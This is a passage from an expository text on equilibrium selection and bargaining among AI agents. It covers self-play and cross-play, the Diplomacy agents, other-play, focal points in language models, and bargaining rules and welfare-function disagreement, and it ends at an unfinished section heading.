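Joint stag and joint hare are both equilibria. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that gives every player a higher payoff than any other, which here is joint stag. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium that is safer when the players are unsure of each other. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is better only when p is above 3/4. In a game of this size, Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance multiplies together what each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. Each hunter would lose 1 by deviating from joint stag and 3 by deviating from joint hare. The products are 1 and 9, so joint hare is risk dominant.

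Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, but Harsanyi dropped that priority from a later version of the theory. A designer who chooses between the two criteria is guessing how the other agent will play. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner's designer also chose payoff dominance is at least 75%.

Neither criterion helps in Bach or Stravinsky, because neither concert is better for both friends and the products tie at 3 × 2 and 2 × 3. The full theory gives an answer, but a poor one. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the theory requires a solution that doesn't depend on how the players or actions are labeled. Swapping both the friends and the concerts leaves the game unchanged. Only the mixed equilibrium also stays the same, and it gives each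 friend an expected payoff of 1.2. Treutlein and colleagues also consider the theory's solution infeasible to compute for large games.

### What self-play selects

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, and the equilibrium it reaches can depend on where training starts. Suppose two hunters start by choosing at random, so that each hunts stag half the time. Stag then earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so training pushes both towards hunting hare, which is the risk-dominant equilibrium. If they instead start by hunting stag 80% of the time, stag earns 3.2 and training pushes both towards stag.

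Researchers can steer self-play towards equilibria with higher payoffs in many ways, but these methods don't help when several equilibria have the same payoff. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left or right, or by slowing down. Robots trained by self-play learn to swerve to one side, and which side they learn is random. Robots from the same training run therefore pass each other safely, but robots from different runs crash half the time.

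A designer can find this out before deployment by training several agents separately and pairing each with every other. The scores form a cross-play matrix, such as this one for three imaginary runs, where a safe pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0.

| | Run 1 (right) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 2 (left) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 3 (right) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

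The self-play scores on the diagonal average 1, while the three pairings of different runs average 1/3. A designer who checks only the diagonal will think the robots are ready. Bargaining agents trained under different ideas of fairness can likewise succeed in self-play but fail when paired with each other.

### An agent that learned Diplomacy from scratch

Researchers at Facebook AI Research, later Meta AI, used the board game Diplomacy as a much larger test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins outright by holding 18. Players write orders for all their units, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need temporary allies. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and have to signal through their moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn.

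*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. DORA uses one neural network to estimate how well each player will do from a position and another to propose plausible moves. On each turn, it treats the proposed moves as a small one-turn game and approximates an equilibrium, using the first network to score the positions that would follow. To find moves the second network missed, it makes random local changes to good moves, adds any that beat the current equilibrium, and solves the small game again. DORA plays the resulting equilibrium against itself, and training adjusts both networks to match what the search found.

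In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. Its play was superhuman but fell well short of the guarantee that an exact equilibrium would give. An opponent trained to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time, or 86% when DORA searched for extra moves during play.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of an agent against six copies of another in the seven-player game. An agent as good as its opponents should score 1/7, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent, uses networks trained on human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" agent learns from equilibria as DORA does, but it starts from networks trained on human games and keeps choosing its practice moves from the human-like proposals.

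| One copy of | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 14.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 14.3% | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | 14.3% |

If one agent were simply stronger than another, it would score above 14.3% among six copies of the other, and the other would score below 14.3% among six copies of it. The human-started agent is stronger than SearchBot in this sense. But DORA and SearchBot each do badly among copies of the other, as do DORA and the human-started agent. A second DORA, trained the same way from a different random start, scored 3.2% among six copies of the first, and the first scored 7.5% among six copies of the second.

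Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria. An attack fails unless the supporting order matches it exactly, so a newcomer that expects its neighbours to attack from the other side will keep giving orders that don't match theirs. The matrix can't rule out the simpler explanation that each agent's networks may evaluate positions poorly when unfamiliar opponents create them. Either problem would leave a designer with much the same result, an agent that plays worse among unfamiliar agents.

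DORA did beat a weaker agent that only imitates people, scoring 22.8% among six copies of it. SearchBot scored 49.4% in the same seat.

### Penalising departures from human play

Starting from human data doesn't keep an agent close to human conventions, because self-play drifts away from them as training goes on. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the human data in play throughout. They first trained a network on human games to predict how likely a person is to make each move. They then changed what the agent maximises, from its expected payoff to

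expected payoff − λ × (distance from the human model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent plays each move exactly as often as the human model predicts. It grows quickly if the agent favours moves that people almost never make. The number λ sets the price of being different. For fixed beliefs about the other players, the best policy plays each move with probability proportional to

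(human probability of the move) × exp(average payoff of the move / λ).

Suppose people attack from the north 90% of the time and from the south 10%, and attacking from the south is worth 0.05 more, on a scale where winning outright is 1. The agent attacks from the south about 15% of the time with λ at 0.1, and about 94% of the time with λ at 0.01. A small λ therefore lets the agent take improvements that people miss. But if the two attacks are equally good and only work when an ally picks the same one, north is the better choice for the agent, because an ally who plays like a person will usually go north. In that case, the human convention determines which equilibrium the agent should play.

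People differ in how closely they follow convention, so while the agent searches for an equilibrium, it repeatedly draws a λ for each player from a range of values. It then chooses its own move using a low λ, which lets it play better than the conventional play it predicts from the others. This search replaced DORA's during both training and play.

The researchers called the result Diplodocus and tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was present but not which player it was. Over 50 games each, the two versions scored an average of 27% and 26%, with standard errors of 4 points. DORA averaged 13%, and an agent trained to play the best reply to the human model averaged 23%. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even the best-reply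 agent.

The designs differed more clearly when tested against a mixed population of other AI agents. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, the best-reply agent 18%, and DORA 13%. An agent that started from human data but had no penalty scored 15%, so most of Diplodocus's lead over DORA came from the penalty or from the way Diplodocus modelled different players. Bakhtin and colleagues think the best-reply agent does worse because it learns to exploit blunders that the human model makes but real people don't.

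Both agents are now dated. Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, combined this kind of planning with a language model and negotiated in English. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league. Much of the later work on cooperating agents uses general-purpose language models, which learn human conventions from text instead of from records of one game. The kind of penalty used in Diplodocus is still used, because a standard way of training language models on human feedback also penalizes them for moving away from an earlier version of themselves.

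### Coordinating without human data

A designer may have no record of how the other players behave. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask what learning method the designers should agree on if they can't coordinate on anything else. In their main example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9.

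Self-play trains an agent to choose one of the nine levers that pay 1 when both agents choose the same one. Two separately trained agents choose the same lever about one time in nine, so they earn an average of 0.11. Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues propose, reliably chooses the tenth lever and earns 0.9.

Other-play uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling actions and situations that leave the game unchanged. The nine levers with the same payoff can swap labels, but the tenth can't because its payoff is different. In self-play, an agent looks for the policy that scores best with a copy of itself, whereas in other-play the copy's labels are shuffled at random using one of these symmetries. An agent that always pulls lever 3 will match its shuffled partner only one time in nine, but one that always pulls the tenth lever will match every time. To train an agent this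 way, a designer shows each player a separately shuffled version of the same game. Robots trained with other-play would slow down instead of swerving, provided that slowing down is better than an even chance of a crash.

In the lever game, an agent can't do better than other-play if its partner's designer chose other-play too. But ordinary self-play never picks the tenth lever, so an other-play agent paired with a self-play agent scores zero, whereas pulling one of the other nine levers at random would have earned 0.11 on average. The principals therefore have to agree on a training method, which is a smaller version of the agreements in Clifton's deployment game. Someone also has to supply the list of symmetries. Other-play assumes that all players want the same outcome, so it doesn't address bargaining.

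Hu and colleagues tested other-play in the card game Hanabi. Other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when each played with a separately trained partner, and preliminary tests with people gave the same result. However, the basic version of other-play still scored 8 points lower (out of a possible 25) with separately trained partners than with the partners it trained with.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from the method itself. Hu and colleagues had wrongly assumed that other-play always has one best answer. Suppose two players try twice to pull the same lever out of two identical ones, and each sees what the other pulled the first time. If they matched, they can match again by both staying or by both switching. Shuffling the labels doesn't distinguish these rules, because neither depends on the labels. One training run could produce an agent that stays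 and another an agent that switches, and after a first match those two agents would always pull different levers.

One technical fix is for every agent to use the same procedure to break such ties. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with this addition is the best possible solution to the problem as Hu and colleagues framed it. They don't regard this as a success, because designers who can share an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could have shared an arbitrary lever, and the purpose was to coordinate without any such agreement. They propose, but don't solve, a stricter problem in which designers may share high-level ideas about a method but not code, parameters or random seeds.

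### Focal points in language models

People often solve these problems with the information that other-play discards. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people should meet if they lost each other in New York City and couldn't communicate. The possible meeting places have names and histories that make some of them stand out. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that players converge on because it stands out. Language models learn about the same places from text, so they might be able to find focal points without special training.

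Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in each of Amsterdam and Nottingham. The experiment used 14 questions in each city, each with a short list of options, such as five times of the week or five prizes. In the "pick" task, participants simply chose an option. In "guess", they tried to predict a partner's choice. In "coordinate", both partners scored if they chose the same option.

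The study measured agreement with an index: the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. The index is about 1 if participants choose at random, and 5 if they all agree on a question with five options. If 30 out of 50 people choose one of five options and the other 20 split evenly among the remaining options, two randomly chosen people agree 39% of the time and the index is 1.94.

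The averages below compare people with models from two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model column measures agreement within that family.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
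| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The "pick" rows suggest a less impressive explanation for the coordination that Aharon and colleagues call remarkable. The models mostly agree because they have similar tendencies, and they would agree nearly as often if nobody asked them to. In Nottingham, people's index rose from 1.20 to 2.18 when they had a reason to agree, while Llama's rose only from 2.21 to 2.50. These tendencies are less useful across families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open GPT-oss series, the models remained competitive in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better at guessing and coordinating in Nottingham.

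On individual questions, the models often chose differently from people. Asked to coordinate on a prize, people overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. Given five years to choose from, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, and the models tended to choose whichever option came first. A prompt that recommended the most distinctive option moved the models to Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and raised their index of agreement to 2.86, almost identical to the human 2.88. But a model that chooses Ontario and a person who chooses Florida still score nothing together. The index can't detect this because, like a self-play score, it measures only agreement within a group.

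Aharon and colleagues ran two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that longer reasoning did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the list was in random order. This fits the theory, since no amount of reasoning from the payoffs can break a tie between options with equal payoffs.

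A "culture" prompt did help. It told the models that they were in Nottingham or Amsterdam and asked them to choose as a local person would. With it, the pooled models matched or beat the human index in both cities. On the question about times of the week, the models had been split between two answers, and the prompt moved nearly all of them to Saturday night, which was also the human choice. But in the guess and coordinate tasks, the ordinary prompt said that the partner was another language model, while the culture prompt said that it was a person from the city. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the models whom they were playing with.

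Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from people and the larger GPT-oss model. On the Nottingham coordinate task, this lowered the index by 0.87 from the level for people alone, which would leave it at roughly 1.3, not far above chance. With the culture prompt, the drop was still 0.49. For Amsterdam, the prompt reduced the drop from 0.54 to 0.09. A designer can therefore narrow the gap between models and people by describing the partner, but the size of the improvement depends on whose conventions the model has to match. The main results come from open models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have learned more about Nottingham.

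The study's Bargaining Table game adds a conflict of interest. Two players sit at different squares of a board scattered with discs of various values. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its full value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of its value. Each disc is therefore a version of Bach or Stravinsky. For a disc worth 3, the two equilibria give the players 3 and 0 or 0 and 3, and each player loses 0.6 if they disagree. A game with five discs has 32 equilibria. An obvious focal point is to give each disc to the closer player.

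Aharon and colleagues matched agents in the first player's seat with the recorded choices of university students.

| First player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Program that gives each disc to the closer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

The language model did better than the students for both sides and behaved much like the program that divides discs by distance. But the greedy program earned the most for itself, because the students' recorded moves couldn't change in response. When two greedy programs met, each lost 20.8. An agent that follows the focal point is therefore a good partner but easy to exploit, and this experiment doesn't show how it would do against people who had noticed its strategy.

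Across reasoning settings, moving from the smaller GPT-oss model to the larger one raised the human side's average payoff from 18.8 to 32.0 and left the model's own at about 28.5. Telling the larger model to maximise its own payoff slightly reduced that payoff, to 27.3.

### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

Agents that can watch one another can coordinate by following the majority, so they don't have to find a focal point in advance. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied this with groups of up to 1,000 agents, all running on the same language model. The agents start evenly split between two meaningless options. The simulation picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the others' current choices, and prompts it to choose which option to support. The agents have no memory or reward, and the prompt doesn't tell them to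 agree.

For most of the models, one number was enough to describe the behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues call it the majority force, β. If m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, an agent chooses the first option with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(βm)).

Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so m is 0.2. At β = 0.5, an agent picks that option 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks towards half. At β = 3.75, it does so 82% of the time, and the majority grows; the turning point is β = 1.

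Complete agreement requires a stronger pull toward the majority, measured by β. When a group is almost unanimous, each agent picks the minority option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents contains about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. This number is below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But β usually falls as the group gets larger, so each model has a critical group size beyond which its agents would take impractically long to agree.

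De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group they examined. Evidence at that size is limited, because the GPT-4 Turbo timing comes from a single run and the Claude figure from its measured β. These models all date from 2023 and 2024. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026, and Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that every model obeys the same mathematical law. In the preprint, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and sometimes went against small majorities.

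This worked only when the options had meaningless names. When the researchers called them "yes" and "no", the models favoured "yes" so strongly that the next agent did not reliably follow even a unanimous group. An option's name can therefore outweigh what everyone else is doing, which matters to designers who expect agents to adopt local conventions after deployment.

Nothing in the set-up favours either option, so a second group of 1,000 could settle on the other one. Each group would look perfectly coordinated, and an agent that moved between them would have to notice the difference and switch. With no memory and no stake in the outcome, these agents could switch without losing anything. In a stag hunt, the same tendency to follow the majority would keep a group hunting hare long after every member would have preferred stag. De Marzo raises a similar worry in Öz's article, that individually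 well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful collective pattern through conformity alone. He also says the results show only a basic ingredient of cooperation, not that the agents can work together on complex tasks.

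## Choosing a rule for dividing the gains

Principals care how their agents divide a gain, because each hour or dollar that goes to one side is lost to the other. They don't care which convention the agents adopt when several options are equally good for everyone. Each side can often give a respectable reason for the division it prefers. Economists have turned the most common reasons into exact rules, and a designer can build one of them into an agent.

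Suppose agents A and B are negotiating how to divide ten hours on a computing cluster. A could use all ten hours, but B's job takes only five. Each agent's payoff is the number of hours it uses. If they don't agree, neither gets any time, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

### Four bargaining rules

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the main rules. In the table below, a and b are the payoffs of A and B under an agreement, and a₀ and b₀ are their payoffs without one. An agent's aspiration, written a* or b*, is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other agent no worse off than it would be without an agreement. Here A's aspiration is 10 and B's is 5.

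| Rule | Agreement it picks | Hours for A and B from (0, 0) | Hours for A and B from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | the largest value of (a − a₀)(b − b₀) | 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 |
| Egalitarian | the largest equal gains, a − a₀ = b − b₀ | 5 and 5 | 6 and 4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the largest gains for which (a − a₀)/(a* − a₀) = (b − b₀)/(b* − b₀) | 6⅔ and 3⅓ | 6.92 and 3.08 |
| Utilitarian | the largest value of a + b | any full division from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 | the same |

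The Nash rule selects 5 and 5 because 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest product available; 6 and 4 would give only 24. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of its aspiration, here two-thirds. The utilitarian rule ranks these divisions equally because each adds up to ten hours.

The last column shows what happens if A could get two hours elsewhere should the talks fail. The Nash rule then maximises (a − 2) × b, which is 16 when A gets 6 hours and B gets 4, but only 15 when each gets 5. A therefore gains an hour because it has the alternative, even though it never uses it.

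### What each rule gives up

John Nash defended his rule in 1950 by listing properties, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should have. The agreement should be Pareto-optimal. Symmetry requires equal payoffs when the problem looks the same from both sides. Scale invariance requires that the agreement stay the same when the units in which one agent measures its payoffs change. Contraction independence, as Kıbrıs calls it, requires the agents to keep the chosen agreement if it is still available after some others are removed. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms.

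Contraction independence is the most controversial of these axioms. If B could use all ten hours, symmetry would require a split of 5 and 5. B's limit removes only the divisions that give B more than five hours, so the Nash rule still picks 5 and 5. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to this axiom in 1975. Under their rule, B's share falls from 5 hours to 3⅓ because the limit halves the best result B could hope for.

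Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up with less when more agreements become possible and the other agent's aspiration stays the same. Suppose engineers find a way to run the two jobs together that gives A the equivalent of eight hours and B the equivalent of four. All the old agreements are still available, and the aspirations are still 10 and 5. The Nash rule moves from (5, 5) to (8, 4), because 8 × 4 is more than 5 × 5. B therefore loses the equivalent of an hour because of a technical improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves from (6⅔, 3⅓) to (8, 4), and both agents gain.

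Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, an agent can still lose when more agreements become possible. If B becomes able to use all ten hours, A's share falls from 6⅔ to 5. Under the egalitarian rule, no agent ever loses in this way, a property called strong monotonicity. Kalai showed in 1977 that no other rule satisfies both strong monotonicity and three milder axioms.

The drawback of the egalitarian rule is that it depends on how the agents' payoffs compare. Suppose every hour is worth twice as much to B as to A. Equal gains then require 6⅔ hours for A and 3⅓ for B. The utilitarian rule, which did not single out a division before, now selects 5 and 5, because an hour adds more to the total payoff when it goes to B. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky divisions don't change. But doubling all of B's payoffs has no effect on B's choices, so nobody can tell from those choices whether an hour is worth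 twice as much to B as to A. A designer who uses the egalitarian or utilitarian rule therefore needs both principals to accept a common unit. Money may be suitable for two firms with similar finances, but it is less convincing for a firm and a private person.

| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | yes | yes | weakly | yes |
| Symmetric | yes | yes | yes | yes |
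| Scale invariant | yes | yes | no | no |
| Contraction independent | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Individually monotonic | no | yes | yes | no |
| Strongly monotonic | no | no | yes | no |

"Weakly" means that the egalitarian rule avoids only agreements that could be changed to benefit both agents. If hours were worth twice as much to A instead, the rule would give A 2.5 hours and B 5. The other 2.5 hours would go unused, because B has no use for them and giving them to A would make the gains unequal. The utilitarian rule's weakness is that it ignores the disagreement point. If B could get an hour elsewhere, giving A all ten hours would still count as a utilitarian solution, though B would do better to walk away. A designer can fix this by considering only agreements that both sides prefer to disagreement.

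All four rules depend only on payoffs. They give the same division whether B can use only five hours because its job is small or because its principal bought poor hardware, and critics of the theory object to this.

The outcome under each rule also depends on what the agents report. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B could claim that it can use all ten hours and get 5 instead of 3⅓. Under the Nash rule, A could invent an alternative worth two hours. Attitudes to risk also affect the outcome. In Kıbrıs's main example, a country negotiating to join the European Union wants to keep a high tariff on imports from it. If the country becomes more risk-averse, the tariff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 under the Nash rule and to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. An agent using either rule therefore has a reason to appear less risk-averse than its principal is.

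### When the two sides use different rules

Suppose A and B each submit a demand without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to ten hours or less, each gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Each agent uses either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to decide what to demand.

| | B uses Nash (demands 5) | B uses Kalai-Smorodinsky (demands 3⅓) |
|---|---|---|
| A uses Nash (demands 5) | 5, 5 | 5, 3⅓ |
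| A uses Kalai-Smorodinsky (demands 6⅔) | 0, 0 | 6⅔, 3⅓ |

If each agent uses the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 11⅔ hours and both get nothing. If each uses the rule that favours the other, 1⅔ hours go unused. This is a game of Chicken, in which insisting on the favourable rule is equivalent to refusing to swerve. A does better with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule only if the probability that B also uses it is above 3/4. So a bargaining solution settles the division only if both designers choose the same solution, and they face another bargaining problem in choosing it.

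Eric van Damme showed in 1986 that one procedure for settling such conflicts favours the Nash rule. Each agent declares a rule. If the results conflict, neither agent may get more than its own rule has just given it, and both rules are applied again to the agreements that remain. Suppose A declares the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B declares the Nash rule. A's first result, 6⅔ hours, becomes the most that A can get. This lower maximum reduces A's result under its own rule to 5.71 hours, then 5.33, and eventually 5. The Nash rule gives each agent 5 hours every time because it satisfies contraction independence, so removing the other agreements doesn't change its result. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both agents to declare the Nash rule. But someone who rejects contraction independence has little reason to accept a procedure that favours rules satisfying it.

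Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers also supports the Nash rule, since very patient players in that model arrive at the same division. Designers of AI intermediaries sometimes use the rule for such reasons, and *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) treats it as the benchmark for agents that arrange supply contracts or settle legal disputes. The people these agents act for may prefer a different rule. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but older experiments did not consistently support any of the models.

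### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when learning agents follow different rules in the same game. They describe each rule as a welfare function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the players together. Normative disagreement occurs when principals train their agents separately on inconsistent welfare functions.

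Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. Meeting at the Bach concert gives the players 4 and 1, meeting at the Stravinsky concert gives them 2 each, and going to different concerts gives them nothing. Bach is the utilitarian choice because its total is larger, 5 against 4. Stravinsky is the egalitarian choice because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. A coin toss between the two concerts is best under the Nash rule, because it gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of these is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. In the symmetric version, a fair coin toss satisfies all of these rules.

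The study used four environments. Two have a single obvious way to cooperate:

- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperate.
- In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour, so cooperation means leaving the other's coins alone.

The other two are bargaining problems:

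- In the repeated lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, the players have to settle on a concert.
- In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, players can take a "cooperation coin" only by reaching it together, and one player gains more from it. There is also a "disagreement coin", which only the player of its colour can take. The total is largest if the players always take the cooperation coin. A rule that values equality lets the player who gains less take the disagreement coin from time to time.

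Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adjusts an agent's behaviour to account for how the adjustment will affect what its partner learns next. LOLA has no explicit welfare function. The second, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns one way of playing that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the partner. The agent cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes its partner for a while. Some of these agents maximised the total reward, and others maximised the total minus a penalty for unequal recent rewards.

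Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents by how close it came to the best possible result, using whichever welfare function gave the pair the higher score. A score of 0 meant that cooperation failed completely, and a score of 1 meant that the pair did perfectly under at least one welfare function. Agents therefore lost no points for preferring one reasonable outcome to another.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents generally cooperated with partners trained separately from them. In the bargaining problems, they did slightly worse with separately trained partners that had the same welfare function, and much worse with partners that had a different one. Separately trained agents can also do badly together when nobody specifies a welfare function, as happened with LOLA. In the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, different training runs settled on different outcomes,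 and agents from those runs failed when paired. LOLA did better in the asymmetric Coin Game because almost every run reached a roughly egalitarian outcome, so the agents had little to disagree about.

### Agents that can switch rules

Ordinary tit-for-tat agents had no good response to a partner with a different idea of fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't count the partner's choice as a defection, but they couldn't adapt to it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they sometimes mistook a fair move for a defection and punished it.

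Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, which have a set of welfare functions instead of one. Each agent starts with one function from its set and picks again at random from the set when its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that is inconsistent with every function in its set. If two agents have the same set of two functions and redraw at the same time, they have a 1/2 chance of matching on each attempt and a 7/8 chance of matching within three attempts.

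The scores below are for the asymmetric Coin Game. Rows show one player's functions, and columns show the other's.

| | Total only | Equality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scores 0.12. Making one of its players adaptive raises the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player adapts. But the opposite mismatch scores 0.92 without any adaptation. Stastny and colleagues don't explain the difference. A mismatch probably does harm when the player who gains less from the cooperation coin believes in equality, because that player takes its disagreement coins and its partner punishes it. If the player who gains more believes in equality, it is willing to make a concession its partner never asks for. In the computing example, too, rules that favour one's own side waste all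 ten hours, while rules that favour the other side waste only 1⅔.

A flexible agent can be exploited by one that insists on a single welfare function. In the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky, two flexible agents average about 3 and 1.5 per round, ignoring the rounds they lose while searching for a match. If the player who prefers Stravinsky accepts only the egalitarian function, the flexible partner always settles on Stravinsky, and each gets 2. If the player who prefers Bach accepts only the utilitarian function, the payoffs are 4 and 1. Each player gains by being stubborn with a flexible partner, but two stubborn players get nothing, so the designers again face a game of Chicken, this time over how many welfare functions to include.

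Stastny and colleagues argue that better switching procedures can't remove this trade-off. If an agent always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome, whichever rule its partner favours, it has to accept any rule the partner insists on. Partners then do best by insisting on the rule that benefits them most. To avoid ever rewarding such insistence, the agent has to let cooperation fail some of the time. They also prove, for a class of repeated games, that two strategies can each be ideal when played against themselves but punish each other indefinitely when they meet, leaving each with no more than an entirely hostile opponent would allow it.

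These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The agents were small networks that knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of welfare functions and the switching procedure by hand.

### Ideas of fairness in language models

A language model absorbs ideas about fairness from its training text, so a designer may not know which rule an agent follows. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) summarises earlier findings that fair bargaining by language models comes from this initial training and is not guaranteed. In one older experiment, further training to maximise reward in a negotiation game destroyed the balance between the two sides. The paper concludes that a separate mechanism should enforce fairness while the agent is running. That would make an agent consistent, but a counterpart could still enforce a different rule.

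*Sharing the Road* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2021 experiment with language models. Its agents bargain over road space on behalf of autonomous and human-driven vehicles in 45 traffic situations. When only one side had a fairness objective, the agreement rate differed by 28.89 percentage points depending on which side had it. The gap shrank to 15.56 points when the researchers took away the agents' knowledge of traffic. In the asymmetric Coin Game, too, the result of a mismatch depended on who held which view. The paper suggests that a model may take fairness to mean allowing for different safety needs, not simply giving up road space. Designers therefore can't infer from the instruction "be fair" which bargaining rule an agent will use.

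Models may also fail to recognize that the choice of rule is open to disagreement. In the purely cooperative games of *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents justified whatever convention they had chosen as the only natural one. An agent that did the same when bargaining could easily mistake a counterpart's sincere idea of fairness for an attempt to exploit it.

Agreement rates give little information about fairness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers while people made concessions because of fairness norms, yet the total gains could be similar. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiation tasks between buyers and sellers. Claude's agreements captured nearly all the available gains in 21.2% of tasks, but were also reasonably even in only 8.5%. For GPT-5.4, the figures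 were 14.5% and 8.1%. A deal counted as even if its Nash product was at least 0.20, with the largest possible total set at 1, so a deal that captured all the gains could be split as unevenly as 72 to 28 and still pass. An evaluator who preferred the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would have set a different threshold.

A language model can adapt by looking for an authority that others already accept. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built agents that learn from their peers which of several institutions a group treats as authoritative. These agents cooperated more stably than agents without the module. This should help an agent that joins an established community, but it doesn't help two agents from communities with different authorities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the compatibility of norms from different agent populations as a direction for further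 research.

### Refusing some unfair offers

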